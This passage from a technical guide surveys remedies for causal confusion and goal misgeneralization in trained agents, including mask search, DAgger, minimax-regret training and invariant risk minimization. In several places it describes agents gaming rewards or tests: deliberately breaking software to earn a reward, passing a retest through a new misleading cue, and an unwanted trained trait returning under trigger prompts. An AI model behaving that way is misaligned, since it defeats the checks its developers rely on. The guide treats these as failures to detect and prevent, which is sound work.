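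If there is no reward to score the masks, an expert can help judge them. The developer runs the policy under random masks, picks the situations in which its actions vary most from mask to mask, such as a pedestrian ahead with the brake light off, and asks the expert what to do in them. The developer then scores each mask by its agreement with the expert's answers. This method also found the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper, but it led to lower final rewards and did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

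A mask can cleanly remove a false cause only if that cause has its own input. To test this, de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs so that each one combined every variable. The reward fell from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries. A mask also can't supply a cause that is missing from the inputs, such as a siren that only the driver heard.

### Asking the expert about the agent's own mistakes

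DAgger corrects the policy without identifying the false cause. The developer trains a clone, lets it act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the clone reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains, usually several times. A car that ignores pedestrians will produce many situations with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off. The expert labels them all "brake", and after enough of them the light no longer predicts the right action.

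DAgger doesn't need separate inputs or a list of suspects, but it needs many more labels than the mask search. De Haan and colleagues explain that they use queries only to choose among a limited number of causal graphs, while DAgger uses labels to learn the right action directly. Letting a half-trained policy make mistakes can also be dangerous outside a simulator.

Neither kind of query helps if the expert shares the error. The operators in the cache example restart the cache out of habit, so they would label many situations "restart" and reinforce the agent's belief. The developer would do better to score the agent on whether its deployments succeed, with a penalty for the time its restarts take.

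### Robots that see through cameras

True and false causes rarely come as separate inputs in camera images, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the mask search to such images in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, using a system called Causal-ACT. Their simulated robot had to pick up a red cube with its right arm and pass it to its left. Six other cubes lay in the same places in every training demonstration. With those cubes present, a standard policy succeeded 89% of the time and Causal-ACT 96%. The table gives the results without the six extra cubes.

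| Training | Success without the other cubes |
|---|---|
| Standard | 23% |
| Causal-ACT, with the best mask found | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, with a random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, with no mask | 2% |
| Standard, with six other cubes of varying color and position | 34% |
| Standard, with one to six such cubes, each number equally common | 91% |

The random mask already did twice as well as the standard policy, so much of the improvement came from training under random masks and the rest from the search. The likely reason for the 2% is that the network had almost never received all its features at once.

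Varying the number of cubes worked better than the search, even though every demonstration in that set included extra cubes. But it requires new demonstrations and a developer who already suspects the cubes are the problem. The search is more useful when nobody knows which part of the image the policy wrongly relies on.

Chen and colleagues use a proof to argue that the method does not need separate inputs. The proof shows that the expert's action is a definite function of its causes, but not that a mask can remove a false cause that shares a feature with a true one. The extra cubes were probably unusually easy to mask, because they never moved in training and each of the 153,600 masked features comes mainly from one region of the image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, with so many features, the search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks.

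Developers who use this method should move or remove background objects while they score the masks. A driving policy's own mistakes break the link between light and braking, but a robot's mistakes do not remove the six cubes from the background. If the cubes are always there, a mask that relies on them may score as well as one that doesn't.

### Rewarding the agent for proving its model wrong

A developer who controls the environment can train the agent itself to break the correlation. Volodin and colleagues first collect data with a random policy and fit a causal model that predicts each variable from the variables one step earlier. They then train an agent with a reward for producing data that may contradict the model, add this data to the rest, refit the model and repeat.

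In one grid world, the agent has to eat to stay alive and can collect keys that open chests. On some maps it usually picks up a key before it reaches the food, so it learns a false causal model in which having a key raises health. To find the error, the agent has to use up the key on a chest and then eat.

The experiments compared three special rewards. The first tests a single arrow, such as the one from keys to health, by rewarding the agent for having many keys and low health at the same time. The second rewards it for setting one variable to a chosen value while little else changes, and the third rewards it for reaching any situation in which the model predicts badly. On the maps with the misleading key, random actions and training on the game's own reward very rarely led to the correct model. Training on the special rewards led to it more often, and on one map the reward for bad predictions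 worked best because it doesn't require choosing the right variable to test. The other two stopped producing useful behavior as the number of variables grew.

This is a small-scale demonstration. The researchers defined the variables by hand and used linear models. They measured whether the model was correct but did not measure whether the agent then played better.

The special reward can also encourage harmful behavior. To test whether restarting the cache makes deployments succeed, the training would reward the cache agent when it restarts the cache and the deployment then fails. The agent could earn this reward by deploying in busy hours, which would be informative, but it could also deliberately break the software, so this training should be done in a test system.

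### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so it may produce a policy that fails badly in rare situations. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.5% of a mouse's training mazes, and a mouse that always goes to the corner gets a reward of 0 in those mazes instead of 1. This lowers its average reward by only 0.005. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop with this policy.

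Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy π whose worst regret is as small as possible:

min over π, max over θ: [ V(best policy, θ) − V(π, θ) ]

Here θ is a level and V is the average reward a policy earns in it. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in any maze with the cheese elsewhere, however rare those mazes are, so training can't end with that policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that if a policy's worst regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible under any later mix of the same levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe everything about the level, and the guarantee is weaker otherwise.

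The training system generates levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps. The paper tests these methods on three maze games. In the game with cheese in the corner, ordinary training failed until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere, although 2% had been enough in CoinRun. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. When ACCEL could calculate the exact best possible score for each level, it succeeded in all three games even if only one level in 100,000 exposed the wrong goal.

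The best possible score can be calculated exactly in a small maze but not in most real tasks. The usual substitute is the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the level, which can be much too low. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent wastes its time on keys and never opens more than one chest. Its estimated regret is close to zero, so the system drops the level the agent most needs to practice. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

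The methods also fail if training contains no level that exposes the error, unless the random changes can create one. They need the reward to be correct in unusual levels too, where the designer is most likely to have made a mistake.

Another problem arises when some regret is unavoidable. An agent that must guess which of two doors hides the exit will sometimes guess wrong, however well it is trained. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that the system may then keep choosing levels where the agent can't improve and neglect those where it can. In experiments, agents trained with their refinement, ReMiDi, kept learning where agents trained with the ordinary version stalled.

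### Swapping values between recorded states

Ding and colleagues address correlations that come from a hidden common cause, such as the one between daylight and heavy traffic. They can't change the hidden cause, so they alter some of the agent's recorded states to imitate such a change. They pick a state s and one of its variables i, say brightness, then search a batch of other states for the state k with the largest value of

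(sⁱ − kⁱ)² / Σ_{j≠i} (sʲ − kʲ)²

This state differs greatly from s in brightness but is otherwise as similar as possible. They copy its brightness into s, which turns a busy road by day into a busy road at night, a scene the agent had hardly ever seen.

Nobody observed what would happen next on that road, so a second network predicts the next state and the reward. Ding and colleagues train this network to use as few inputs as possible, hoping it will not learn the same false correlation. The agent then trains on a mixture of real and altered data.

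After the hidden factor changed, this agent earned more than the standard agent in all eight driving and robot-arm tasks. On a scale where the standard agent's reward in training conditions is 1, this agent scored 0.99 in the brightness task, compared with 0.56 for the standard agent, and 0.61 in the door task, compared with 0.08. It lost little in training conditions, where it scored at least 0.92 in every task. Without the predicting network's causal graph, its score in one driving task fell from 1.02 to 0.51.

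The swaps can also break real causal links. Copying only the rainfall from another state, for instance, could put heavy rain on a dry road. The share of altered data therefore matters: the method worked well at 20% to 70% and gave no protection at 1%, while above 80% the agent did badly even in training conditions. Ding and colleagues tested the method only on states described by a short list of numbers, because swapping "brightness" between two camera images is much harder.

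### Comparing records from several sources

When a developer has only records, but from several sources, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose looking for relationships that are the same in every source. They assume that the causes determine the outcome in the same way even as other things vary, so an association that changes from source to source is probably not causal.

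Suppose a second company's operators restart the cache in 60% of quiet deployments and 40% of busy ones, and everything else is the same as at the first company.

| Records | Success with a restart | Success without one | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 82% | 58% | 70% |
| Second company | 74% | 66% | 70% |

Restarts appear to help by 24 points in one company and 8 in the other, so no single rule based on restarts is right for both. Predicting 70% for every deployment is right on average in both, and is also correct for an agent that decides on restarts itself.

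The practical version of the method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (the slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

R_e is the prediction error in source e, Φ is the predictor, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Multiplying all the predictions by w makes them more or less extreme. If a small change in w would reduce the error in some source, the slope of the error there is not zero, which adds to the penalty. If a predictor relies on an association that varies between sources, its predictions tend to be too extreme in one source and not extreme enough in another.

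Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits that they had colored red or green. The digit's shape indicated the right label 75% of the time. Color indicated it 90% of the time in one training source and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A model trained the ordinary way relies more on color and fails in the test, whereas a model trained with the penalty relies more on shape.

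A small change in the numbers can make the method harmful. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies a simplified version of the task in which shape was right 90% of the time, while color was right 80% of the time in one training source and 75% in the other. When color was right only 10% of the time in the test, the error was 0.18 for a predictor that used only shape and 0.28 for ordinary training. It was 0.38 for the ideal solution of the linear form on which the practical version of the method is based. All three gave the same yes-or-no answers, so the extra error came from misplaced confidence. The linear form checks only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the error, and some predictors that still use color pass this check. The paper proves that even infinitely many training sources do not always prevent this.

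Invariant risk minimization can also fail when there are too few training sources. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyze a linear model in which the method succeeds only if there are more sources than misleading features. With too few sources, a predictor that uses only misleading features can have a lower training error than the correct one. In the nonlinear case, they prove that a nearly optimal solution can still fail on data far from the training sources, where the developer needs the method to work.

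The method has two further limits in the cache example. If operators at both companies had the same habits, the false association would be equally strong in both sets of records, and the method would keep it. If the second company deployed mostly in quiet hours, its overall success rate would be higher, so even the correct belief that restarts do nothing would not give a single prediction that fits both companies. The method is therefore a reasonable way to find suspicious associations, but it should not be the only safeguard.

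### Asking which goal was meant

New situations can be useful even without rewards. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent trained on ordinary *CoinRun* levels look at 50 unrewarded levels with the coin in random places. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one amounting to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin.

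The agent can then pursue the average of the two hypotheses, or a person can look at one typical image for each and choose between them. If a person chooses, the agent trains further on the chosen hypothesis, still without any real reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
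| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.7% |

An agent that only moves right gets the coin in more than half of the levels, so the improvement from 59.1% to 71.7% is larger than it looks. In one level, the standard agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. But even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

The method requires new situations in which the hypotheses differ, and it fails if none of the hypotheses is the intended goal. How widely it applies is hard to judge because the algorithm is proprietary and the paper tests it on only one game. However, the human part is easy to copy. A developer who can construct two goals that fit the training data can ask which one was meant before the agent has to choose.

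### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading input that the task can do without | Delete the input | No useful information is lost |
| A clone relies on an unknown false cause | Search over masks | A score or an expert, and reasonably separate inputs |
| A clone fails in situations its own mistakes create | DAgger | An expert who does not share the error |
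| The agent avoids evidence against its model | Reward it for contradicting the model | A test system where failures do no harm |
| Revealing situations are rare in training | Minimax-regret training | Correct rewards and a good estimate of the best score |
| Two observed variables share a hidden cause | Swap values between states | A short list of distinct variables |
| An association varies between data sources | Invariant risk minimization | Many varied sources, and a comparison with ordinary training |
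| Several goals fit the training data | Form rival hypotheses and ask a person | New situations in which the goals differ |
| A cue triggers needless tool calls | Penalize unnecessary calls | A judge that the cue does not mislead |
| A language model only runs tests that agree with its guess | Prompts that encourage falsification | A model that benefits from them, since some did worse |

After retraining, the developer should repeat the counterfactual test that exposed the error, but the agent may pass it by relying on a different misleading cue. A driving network whose input no longer includes the brake light may start to rely on the car's speed, which also reveals whether the driver was just braking. The cache agent may stop restarting the cache and instead wait for a particular engineer who happens to work in quiet hours.

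The test must therefore include correlations that the retraining did not target. If the developer has a list of ten suspected false causes, it could retrain the agent on six and keep four for the test. An agent that improves only on the six has probably learned a few exceptions rather than a better causal model. Once the developer trains on the remaining four, the next test needs new ones. The test should also include ordinary tasks, to check that the agent has not lost skills.

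For language models, the wording of the test also matters. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines a technique in which a model is asked to show an unwanted trait during training, so that training is less likely to make the trait permanent. Afterwards, the trait is usually weaker when the request is absent, but it can return when a prompt shares keywords with the request, has a similar structure or even states the opposite. Replacing the request with temporary extra weights led to fewer such triggers, although several remained in one version of the method. Tests of a retrained cache agent should therefore also use prompts that mention restarts in new ways, including one that tells the agent not to restart anything.
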